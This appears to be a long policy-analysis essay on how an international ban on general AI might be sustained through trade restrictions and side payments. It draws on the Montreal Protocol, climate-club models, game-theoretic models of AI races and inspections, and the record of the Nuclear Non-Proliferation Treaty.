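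Countries expected their CFC cuts under the Montreal Protocol to be measured from past production, so they had a reason to produce more before the talks. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) presents evidence that this raised world CFC production. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that incentive by setting the same training limit for everyone. But it lets members keep their chips at monitored sites, so a government that expected a ban would have a reason to buy as many as it could beforehand.

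The second failure came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, had been rising for several years, although members had agreed to end production by 2010. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. A ban on trade with outsiders does nothing about secret production inside a member state. Scientists could detect this breach because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI ban would depend much more on inspectors.

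### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade in a similar way to limit climate change. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. This tariff would be broader than the Montreal restrictions, which covered only the harmful chemicals and products containing them.

Nordhaus modelled tariffs of up to 10% on non-members. With no tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. A tariff of a few percent could hold a large club together at a moderate carbon price, but not at high carbon prices, where membership cost more. Barrett and Dannenberg note that his results included universal, partial and empty clubs, depending on the carbon price and the tariff. They object that Nordhaus assumed all countries had agreed in advance not to retaliate. They also object that he used a computer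 algorithm to find the stable outcome, which hides how hard it might be for governments to reach it.

Whether a trade threat works also depends on how countries differ. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. The threat of an embargo could stabilise an agreement that would otherwise have fallen apart, but for other parameter values it was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. States differ at least as much in what general AI could offer them, so a single tariff would probably be too harsh for some and too weak for others.

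Barrett doubts that severe restrictions would work for the climate. A punishment has to be severe to change a country's behaviour, but punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Members might also respond to a stronger penalty by weakening the obligations so that they never incur it themselves. Under an AI ban, they could do this by arguing for a higher training limit.

Barrett and Dannenberg report that no climate agreement contained a link to trade as of 2019, although an early draft of the Paris agreement had considered several ways to deal with trade measures. Macron told the UN General Assembly in 2018 that countries should sign no more trade agreements with powers that did not respect the Paris agreement. His proposal at the Barbados summit applies the same idea to AI.

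### Would states vote for the link?

The models above mostly assume the link, but governments would first have to agree to it. Carraro and Marchiori modelled identical countries that vote on whether to link two agreements before negotiating either. One agreement provides a public good that outsiders also enjoy, such as lower emissions. The other provides benefits that members can largely keep to themselves. Their example is joint research, but members can also largely keep trade access to themselves.

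They prove that the linked agreement never has more members than the second agreement would have had alone. Suppose three of ten countries would sign a separate AI ban, all ten would sign a separate trade agreement, and seven would sign a treaty combining the two. Under the combined treaty, the ban gains four members and the trade agreement loses three. A country votes for linkage only if it gains more from the larger ban than it loses from the smaller trade agreement.

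Under Carraro and Marchiori's voting rule, every country has to agree to linkage, and each votes yes only if its worst possible outcome with linkage is better than its best possible outcome without it. Without linkage, the best position is often to enjoy open trade while others bear the burden of the ban. A country in that position would vote yes only if it gained from the larger ban even after taking on its own share of the burden. Carraro and Marchiori find that majority voting makes linkage easier, as does being able to exclude outsiders from the benefits of the second agreement.

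For AI, this means that governments that doubt the danger would vote against the link, even though it is meant to bring them in. A coalition could go ahead without them, as the groups in the experiment did when one vote was enough, but it would then disrupt trade and might still end up below the threshold.

### Import bans on AI services

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, proposes that member countries ban imports of AI services developed in countries outside the agreement. The team worries that companies in those countries could undercut companies in member countries by skimping on safety and monitoring. The companies in member countries might then lobby their governments to leave the agreement.

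Like the Montreal restrictions, this penalty would be fairly credible, at least at first, because it protects the members' own AI companies from competition, and those companies would press their governments to enforce it. A general tariff, by contrast, also hurts members' importers and consumers.

The resemblance to the Montreal Protocol weakens over time. Members of that treaty were giving up CFCs anyway and had other chemicals to use instead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that an outsider might develop a more capable model than any available inside the coalition. Members would then be refusing a better product, and they would miss out on more with every improvement. Hospitals and manufacturers would probably start lobbying for exceptions.

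Enforcement could also be difficult. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and a company could resell it under another name. A drug or an engine looks the same whether or not a banned model helped design it, and this kind of problem led the Montreal negotiators to drop their last restriction. A coalition could block a well-known company's service fairly easily, but it could not keep out everything the company's models had helped produce.

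How much the ban hurts an outsider depends on whether it sells AI abroad. A government that wanted general AI for its army or its own economy would lose little if foreigners refused to buy its chatbots, so the coalition would need wider restrictions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests economic sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans for countries that hold many advanced chips and decline to join. The team expects this pressure to work because most of those countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. It would also deny outsiders new chips, which may well be the stronger measure.

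### When one outsider is enough

In the climate models, each additional member helps a little, and a few outsiders do limited harm. A ban on general AI may be closer to all or nothing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a single reckless project outside the coalition could nullify every member's restraint.

Suppose instead that safety is still worth 10 to each of the five states, but only if all of them refrain. If four join and one stays out permanently, each member gets 9 from trade with the other three and nothing from safety, which is less than the 17 it would have had with no ban. In the earlier version, four members with one holdout got 17 each, the same as with no ban.

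A holdout that believed in the danger would join, since joining would bring it 22 and staying out only 5. A holdout that thought the danger was imaginary would weigh only the trade, worth 12, against what it hoped to gain from general AI, and tariffs would not change its mind if it expected to gain more than 12. It could also demand concessions, knowing that the others' restraint would achieve nothing unless it joined.

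This is why the group doesn't rely on trade alone. For any state that moves towards superintelligence, member or not, it proposes steps that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Trade access could still help by reducing the number of states against which those steps would be needed. Watching outsiders is expensive, and the group thinks small countries might hesitate to join early, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost.

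### When the outsider is large

The example also assumes that every state is an equally valuable trading partner. Suppose instead that open trade with one large economy is worth 6 to each of the other four states, and trade between any two of those four is worth 2 to each. A small state still has 12 in trade at stake. If the large economy and one small state have joined, a second small state that joins keeps trade worth 8 and loses trade worth 4. The net gain of 4 exceeds the 3 it could get from building general AI, so it joins. If the three other small states have joined but the large economy has not, a small state that joined would keep trade worth 6 and lose trade worth 6, so it stays out.

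Two members can be enough to make staying outside costly if one is large, even when three smaller members would not be. A coalition that included both the United States and China could probably make staying outside very costly for most countries. If either stayed out, other states could trade with it instead, and many would have to choose between the two. The large outsider would also have a big home market and could retaliate effectively.

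Trade law gives outsiders another way to respond. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that they broke its rules. As Barrett recounts, the European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. A large country outside an AI ban could bring a similar case and could get permission to retaliate if it won.

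It is unclear whether a WTO challenge to the import ban would succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position on linking trade to climate as ambiguous, though past rulings suggest it would look more favourably on multilateral measures than on unilateral ones. That is a reason to write the import ban into the treaty instead of leaving each member to impose its own.

Even a legal ban might seem illegitimate. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it, and warns that an unfair agreement backed by trade restrictions could provoke a trade war. When Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry that a small group was handling the issue. Other countries could easily see the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft AI agreement as a way for the two leaders to protect their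 position, even though the ban would apply to them too.

### The claim that China takes the benefits and avoids the duties

One objection to the whole approach is that China, the most important recipient, would not keep its side of the bargain. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing the obligations. They expect China to cheat on an AI treaty in the same way, while the United States and its allies would obey because their courts enforce treaties.

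They support this history with a single article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment. Evidence from one industry can't establish that China behaves this way consistently, though it can show that the pattern is possible. A proper test would compare China's record across many disputes with those of other large economies.

The contrast they draw with countries under the rule of law is also too sharp. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. Barrett reports that its government had given up on meeting that target. The United States kept its steel tariffs after losing at the WTO and removed them only when retaliation was close. In both cases, compliance depended on whether anyone could impose an effective penalty, which was possible under the WTO but not under Kyoto.

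CFC-11 is a better example for the sceptics, since much of the new pollution came from China, a member that had promised to stop. But the case doesn't show that the Chinese government planned the breach, and emissions fell after others detected it. This is some evidence that exposure can change what happens in China, though the gain from cheating was small in this case.

A weaker version of the claim seems right. A large economy can break an agreement and keep its benefits if its partners find it too expensive to cut off trade. This would apply to the United States as much as to China. Barrett observes that trade sanctions can make joining a treaty attractive once enough others have joined, but still leave each member tempted not to comply. The coalition would therefore have to apply the same restrictions to members that cheat as to states that never joined, and make open trade depend on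 what inspectors find each year.

Dodge and Hochberg think that inspecting AI is close to impossible. If they are right, no trade arrangement with China or any other country could enforce a ban. But they also want the United States to control other countries' access to chips, cloud computing and skilled workers much more strictly, which would also require knowing where chips are and who uses them. Inspectors could use the same information to check compliance with a ban, though it would not by itself show what the chips were computing.

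## Side payments and why paying for restraint can unravel

Trade restrictions make staying out of a ban more expensive. A coalition could instead make joining more attractive with side payments, which are transfers of money, goods or knowledge in return for restraint. It can negotiate these with one state at a time, without disrupting anyone's trade. But it has to work out how much each state would lose by restraining itself, and both sides have to trust each other to keep the bargain for decades.

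### How large the payment must be

If a state values its outside option more than membership, a payment has to cover the difference. For a state that could build general AI, the outside option is to race. The value of racing depends on the state's chance of winning, what winning is worth, and its estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (devices on AI chips that could prove or restrict what the chips do), combine these in a model of two rival powers. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 for each power, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Write $q$ for a state's chance of winning, $w$ for the value of winning and $p$ for the risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth $(1-p)qw$, and with an inducement $B$ the state joins if

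$$1 + B \ge (1-p)\,q\,w.$$

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%. A state should join without any payment unless its chance of winning is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie add that even a state with an 80% chance might join, given plausible values. With the values in their example, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state and the agreement 1, so it would want a payment of at least 0.08, or 8% of the agreement's value. It would join without payment if it put the risk above about 17% or valued winning at less than about 1.39.

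Both values in the example rest on little evidence. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would value it at close to 1. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. For the risk, they started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised this to 10% because a race without coordination would be more dangerous.

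The payment is very sensitive to both values. The table shows what a leader with an 80% chance of winning would need, and the most a laggard with a 20% chance would pay for an agreement.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Leader needs | Laggard would pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 20% | nothing | 0.76 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.16 | 0.46 |
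| 3 | 40% | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A payment between the two states can work only if the race is worth no more to them together than the agreement, which is worth 2. The race is worth $(1-p)w$, where $w$ is the value of winning and $p$ is the risk. If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10%, the race is worth 2.7, and the laggard can't afford the payment the leader would want. At that value of winning, the risk would have to be at least a third for any payment to work.

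One of Aarne and Petrie's rules makes this look easier than it is. They write that if $p > 1/w$, cooperation is stable whatever a state's chance of winning, but their inequality gives $p > 1 - 1/w$. If winning is worth 5, the risk must exceed 80%, not 20%. They also acknowledge that states would rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy them. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the payment in the first row would rise from 0.08 to about 0.13.

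### Who would pay whom

In this model, the side payment goes from the laggard to the leader. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions if the leader had no interest in an equal agreement. The laggard would do this to avoid a race it expected to lose.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the laggard is the harder one to persuade. Their preprint models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which costs both states $H$. Take their case in which the loser gets nothing and a lead in capability counts for a lot. If one state pauses, the other will pause too provided that

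$$H \ge 5.18\,(1-q) - 1,$$

where $q$ is its chance of winning if both pause. A leader with an 80% chance pauses if a catastrophe would cost at least 0.04 times the value of a safe win. A laggard with a 20% chance pauses only if it would cost at least 3.1 times that value.

If a catastrophe means a loss of 2, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the participation condition holds. The compliance condition fails, however, because the laggard does better still by racing while the leader pauses. A payment of about 0.09, made only if the laggard pauses, would be enough to make it prefer pausing. The leader could easily afford this, since it gains about 0.42 from a mutual pause compared with a mutual race.

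These results point in opposite directions because the agreements differ. Roussel and colleagues consider a pause that makes the contest safer but doesn't end it. The leader probably still wins, and the laggard has given up its best chance of overtaking it. Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that preserves the current balance of power, so the leader gives up a likely victory. A general AI ban has no fixed end date, which puts it closer to Aarne and Petrie's case. But if states expect members to lift the ban once alignment research succeeds, and expect today's leader to then build general AI first, the laggard may want compensation too.

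Some states may not need any payment to stay in a ban. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and by 6% a year if both firms kept to the pace of safety research. Both firms are better off holding back if the risk of disaster in a race is equivalent to more than 4% a year.

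Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and can hold back without any payment when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A state in that position probably needs assurance about its rival more than money.

All these models depend on how dangerous governments believe general AI to be. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes that the perceived harm from losing control has risen since 2023. If so, the necessary payments have fallen, though public concern is weak evidence of what a government would give up. A government that hopes for a payment also has a reason to sound less worried than it is, so the coalition would probably overpay some states and fail to win over others.

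### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The calculations above treat a payment as a single number, but one state has to hand something over at a particular time, and either side may want to break the deal afterwards. Stafford and Trager model this problem in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), and ask whether sharing knowledge would solve it. They read the NPT as a bargain of this kind.

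In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. The leader is ahead by some number of units, which is the gap. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery that extends the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.
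4. The state with more knowledge decides how much to share, if any.

Knowledge yields value in every period. The leader gets the full value of any unit that only it has, and the two states split the value of any unit they both have. The first state to reach transformative AI receives a benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

Without a deal, if ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough, both states do research until one of them wins. Otherwise, a state that falls far enough behind gives up.

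Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, both return to what they would have done without a deal, usually a race. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and because the laggard's research no longer causes accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets a growing stock of knowledge that the leader has already paid for and tested.

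In the worked example, the discount factor is 0.95 and research has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery each period. One discovery in ten is transformative AI, so a leader doing research alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. Accidents reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period for every state that does research. Winning the race adds 1 per period to a state's payoff, and losing it subtracts 4.

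With these numbers, both states keep to the deal if the gap is 2. If the gap is 1, the laggard breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the gap is 3 or more, the leader breaks the deal. Each unit the leader shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 in present value, and a laggard that far behind isn't enough of a threat to justify the loss.

The deal depends on losing the race being very harmful to the leader. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader would never share. The deal also fails at every gap if ordinary knowledge is too valuable, because racing is then too rewarding.

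Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive without full monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still comply if transformative AI is many periods away or if accidents are frequent or severe, because secret research is then probably not worth doing. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one unit of it on a fixed schedule. This arrangement fails if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share when the date comes. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so it will go back to racing.

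### Why money can fail where knowledge works

A lump sum fails unless somebody can enforce the contract. Once the laggard has the money, it faces the same choice between racing and holding back as before, except that it can afford more research. The leader foresees this, so it doesn't pay.

A leader that pays the laggard over time can stop paying if the laggard starts to race. But under such a deal, the leader's knowledge grows while the laggard's does not. As the gap widens, the leader has less to fear from a race, so the most it is willing to pay falls.

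Suppose a laggard 6 units behind would give up racing even if nobody paid it. The leader will stop paying at that point. When the gap is 5, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments and leave it too far behind to compete, so it does better to start racing at once. The leader foresees this and won't pay at a gap of 5 either. The same reasoning applies at 4, at 3, and so on back to the start, so the two states never make the deal.

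This reasoning depends on the laggard expecting the last stage of payments to be short. If the leader has a 0.4 chance of a discovery each period, the next one takes 2.5 periods on average. If the chance is 0.02, it takes 50, and the laggard may prefer 50 periods of payments to a race it would probably lose. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, payments in money unravel, while knowledge sharing still works.

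Knowledge sharing avoids the problem because the gap between the leader and the laggard doesn't grow. The laggard can threaten to race as effectively in the hundredth period as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. Keeping a rival close therefore makes the leader's promise to share believable, even though it may look like the main drawback of sharing knowledge.

In other cases, money can sustain a deal when sharing knowledge can't. A likely reason is that the leader can pay just enough to keep the deal going, whereas it loses a full unit per discovery under this form of knowledge sharing. Stafford and Trager also point out that a widening gap makes a deal based on payments more robust to surprises, because a laggard that is far behind has less reason to start racing again. In some cases, the leader pays for a while, then stops, and a race begins.

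Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the leader's AI over the internet without learning how it works. This would presumably have the same weakness as money, since the laggard's own knowledge would not grow and its threat to race would fade.

### What changes when nobody may build it

The main limit of Stafford and Trager's model for this subject is that the leader still builds transformative AI and the laggard is paid to come second, whereas under a general AI ban nobody builds it. They concede that a total ban on some research might be better for humanity when a technology is dangerous enough, but they don't model one.

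A ban requires less of the laggard in one respect. Under their deal, the laggard must accept a future in which its rival has transformative AI and no longer has to fear a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state tries to show beforehand that it would not use a decisive advantage against another state's sovereignty. If the other state doesn't believe this, it might attack first. If a ban holds, no state gains that advantage from general AI, so the laggard doesn't have to rely on such a promise.

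But the leader gives up more under a ban. In the model, it shares knowledge partly because doing so guarantees its victory. A ban rules out that victory, so the leader loses its best reason to pay and may want compensation itself, as in Aarne and Petrie's calculation. It would still want to avoid a catastrophe and to avoid losing to someone else.

A lump sum paid for a promise would be as weak under a ban as in a race, because its weakness doesn't depend on what the leader builds. A lump sum could work if it buys something the recipient can't easily undo. For example, a coalition could pay a country once for its AI chips and take them away.

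The argument against a stream of payments is weaker under a ban on general AI. In the model, payments unravel because the leader keeps advancing and loses its reason to pay. If every state stops, the gap in general AI stays the same and the leader still has that reason.

The laggard's threat may even grow over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a pause that binds both a leader and a laggard. The laggard starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it progresses mostly by picking up the leader's methods and has less to pick up as it gets closer. During the pause neither side's AI improves, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. After one year of compliance the laggard could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. It could therefore ask for more each year, even though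 the visible gap hadn't changed.

Gan doesn't include side payments, but his numbers can be used to see where they could help. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, before inspection costs, and 1 from racing. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, so keeping the same chance of catching one takes more intensive and expensive inspections. By month 24, inspections cost so much that cooperating is worth only 0.7 to each country. A payment from one to the other can't help then, because both would get more from racing.

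An extra benefit from somewhere else could make the agreement worthwhile again. With Gan's numbers, a benefit worth 0.16 to each country would be enough at month 24, provided that a country would lose the benefit if inspectors caught it cheating in time. That is only about half of the 0.3 by which each country falls short, but the benefit also makes cheating less attractive, so the countries can spend less on inspections. The benefit might come from other governments, or from tool AI that only members could use.

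A ban also changes which states are worth paying. In a race, a leader can ignore a state that is too far behind to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that isn't very capable avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But if a ban has stopped the leader, even a state that is far behind may catch up given enough time. A coalition might therefore have to pay states that nobody would bother to pay during a race, and keep paying them for as long as the ban lasted.

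Payments also give the coalition a threat it could carry out. In Stafford and Trager's deal, each side punishes a breach by going back to racing, but under a ban a race is what everyone wants to avoid. Gan finds that a country would respond to a breach by restarting its own programme only if the strategic position it recovered outweighed the added cost and danger. In his main example it does, with the position worth 1.2 and the cost and danger 0.8. He also tries a much higher risk, where a race begun at the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, at least until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. Stopping a payment carries no such danger and saves the payer money, so the threat is easier to believe, though losing the money may not deter a state that expects to win.

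The case for offering knowledge as a side payment is weaker under a ban. In the model, sharing knowledge keeps the gap from growing, but a ban that holds already does this. The only remaining reason to share it is that the recipient wants it, and sharing it could make breakout easier.

That assumes that permitted work doesn't bring the leader closer to general AI. If its tool AI research or growing stock of chips did, its lead in breakout time would widen during the ban, and cash payments could unravel much as they do in the model. Sharing some of that progress would then help keep the leader's promise believable.

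### Paying those who threaten to build

Payment for restraint rewards states that look likely to build general AI. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, the leader shares knowledge with a laggard that is 2 units behind but not with one that is 3 behind. A state at a gap of 3 would therefore have a reason to catch up by one unit, even if it had no hope of winning. Their model fixes the starting gap, so it leaves out states that race in order to get paid.

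A state could easily profit from developing the ability to build general AI just to qualify for payments. Suppose a coalition pays $2 billion a year, indefinitely, to any state that could build general AI within two years. With a discount factor of 0.9, payments that start next year are worth $18 billion today. A government that could reach that position for $10 billion would make a profit, and would bring the world closer to the general AI that the coalition was paying to prevent.

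The coalition could respond by refusing to pay when the threat to race isn't credible. In the case from Roussel and colleagues above, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning would hurt itself by racing against a paused leader if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 3.1 times the value of a safe win.

The coalition doesn't know whether a laggard truly dismisses the danger or is pretending to in order to get money. If the dismissal is sincere, the laggard isn't bluffing. Refusing to pay works well against governments that everyone knows are worried, but they are the least likely to make the threat.

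Bluffing can also harm the state that tries it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, deplores the nuclear bluffing that he thinks led Iran to its "grim fate", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. A state that hinted at a general AI programme would run a similar risk under any ban whose members were prepared to use force. But a coalition that relied on this risk would be deterring extortion with the threat of war, and inducements appeal partly because they might make such threats unnecessary.

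The coalition could also stop tying payments to capability. If it paid every member by a fixed rule, such as a set amount per inhabitant, no state could get more by building up a programme. But this would cost far more. Paying $2 billion a year to each of five states close to general AI costs $10 billion, while paying the same to each of 100 members costs $200 billion. If the coalition kept the total at $10 billion, each member would get $100 million, which would probably not sway the five that matter most.

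A cheaper rule would pay only the states that were already capable on some past date, so that building capability later would earn a state nothing. The date would have to come before states expected the rule, or they would rush to qualify, much as some countries seem to have produced extra CFCs before the Montreal Protocol. The coalition would also have to stick to the rule when a new state came close to building general AI. Paying that state might then be the cheapest way to save the ban, and any state that expected the coalition to give in would have a reason to build.

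A demand for payment can be a request for compensation rather than extortion. The leader in Aarne and Petrie's model, which needs 0.08 to join, would race whether or not anyone offered it money, so the payment compensates it for a real loss. A state commits extortion if it starts a programme only because it hopes to be paid for stopping. The two may look the same from outside, because in both cases a government has large data centres and says it would lose from restraint. A coalition that refused to pay in both cases would avoid encouraging extortion, but it might lose states whose membership it needed.

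States can also use threats once an agreement is in force. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which AI chips stop working unless the major states keep approving updates to the rules built into them. A state with a veto could refuse to approve an update until the others made concessions. To limit this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of those states extend the existing rules, or having the chips fall back on restrictive rules that still allow many ordinary uses.

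Easy extensions create a different danger. If one state could extend the old rules alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some of its chips on the old ones. If an extension needed several states, a few of them could again refuse to extend the old rules unless they won concessions. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because it would give weaker states leverage to demand a fairer share of the benefits or a higher standard of safety.

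## The nuclear bargain and its record

Stafford and Trager read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a deal in which the leading nuclear states share knowledge and the others agree not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, so it is the longest test of whether such an exchange can last. The results are hard to interpret because most of those states had other reasons not to build a bomb.

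### What states exchanged

The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All five had tested one before 1967, the treaty's cutoff. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone (Article I). All other members promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material (Article III).

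Articles IV and VI set out what these members get in return. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and calls for those who can to help the others. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

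People still disagree about which of these promises was made in exchange for restraint. BASIC, a British think tank, describes a bargain that links disarmament with rights to peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, describes inspection in exchange for a pledge to disarm, and leaves out civil technology.

### How the sharing clauses entered the text

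The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. According to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), they built on a policy of keeping nuclear weapons from states that had none, which each had adopted independently at the start of the nuclear age. By around 1960 that policy was breaking down, and the Soviet Union had promised to help China get the bomb.

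In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts affirmed a right to peaceful nuclear energy but obliged nobody to help others exercise it, and they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed making both assistance and disarmament duties. The drafts of January 1968 included softened versions of its proposals. After a debate in the UN General Assembly that spring, the sponsors added equipment and materials to what members should exchange. They also added a reference to the needs of developing countries. States began signing the treaty on 1 July.

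### Was civil technology the price?

The political scientist Dane Swango argues that the superpowers negotiated the treaty mainly to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons, and that civil assistance was not the bargain.

The timing supports him. The United States had offered reactors and training abroad since President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the IAEA had existed since 1957 partly to spread civil technology. States did not have to join the NPT to get this help. In the participation condition, the inducement $B$ counts only if outsiders go without it, so in 1968 it was close to zero. Outsiders even had an advantage. Suppliers had to make sure the IAEA inspected their exports to outsiders, who could keep the rest of their nuclear industry closed to inspectors, while members had to open all of theirs.

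One reply is that the superpowers' motives don't explain why other states signed. Mexico and others pressed for stronger clauses and got them, which suggests that the clauses helped win support. West Germany and Japan also worried that the treaty would hamper their existing civil industries. Article IV reduced their cost of joining, $C$, by promising that they could keep those industries. A lower cost helps satisfy the participation condition as much as a larger benefit does.

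Swango is probably right that few states joined to get technology they could not otherwise have had. That changed in the following decade.

### Making members' access conditional

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The reactor had started up 14 years earlier. According to *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019), most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements after the test. The United States wrote a stricter condition into law in 1978, requiring most recipients to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had set up in response to the Indian test, did not adopt a similar rule for its members until 1992.

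Gibbons uses case studies of how governments decided, and concludes that conditional assistance persuaded states to join the NPT. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt are among those that joined partly to get Western technology. All three had signed by 1970, but Japan did not ratify until 1976, Indonesia until 1979 and Egypt until 1981. The offer therefore seems to have persuaded governments that had already signed to ratify. Case studies can show that officials considered the technology, but not how many states would have stayed out without it.

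The offer failed with the states that most wanted a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to go nuclear, and that five countries did so after 1968. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, which never arrived. It announced its withdrawal in 2003.

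Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty also did not guarantee compliance. Iraq was a member from the start and received civil nuclear assistance, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Whether assistance helps states build weapons

Civil nuclear help can satisfy the participation condition while making breakout easier. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this with a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients were more likely than countries without such agreements to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that civil projects train scientists and supply equipment, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to work.

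Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied a narrower category that he calls sensitive assistance. It covers help with designing a weapon, supplies of bomb material, and help building the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium to make that material. France gave Israel such help in the 1950s. Kroenig found that states receiving sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In a separate study of the suppliers, he found that strategic circumstances best explained which states gave it, and he found no support for the idea that they did it for money. A state was more willing to help a recipient if the two shared an enemy.

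In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation, which ranges from cancer treatment to reactor operation. They found that states that received more help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This is the most awkward finding for the NPT because the IAEA both provided the help and inspected the recipients.

These are correlations, and Christoph Bluth and colleagues challenged the causal claim in a 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann. A government that already wanted a bomb had a reason to seek civil help first, so the ambition could have caused the agreement. Fuhrmann also found, in other work on the same agreements, that suppliers gave civil help to strengthen allies and enemies of their enemies. These recipients tend to face threats, which give them reasons to want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone sells them a reactor. Statistical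 controls can remove part of the bias from both problems, but only where researchers can measure the threat and the ambition.

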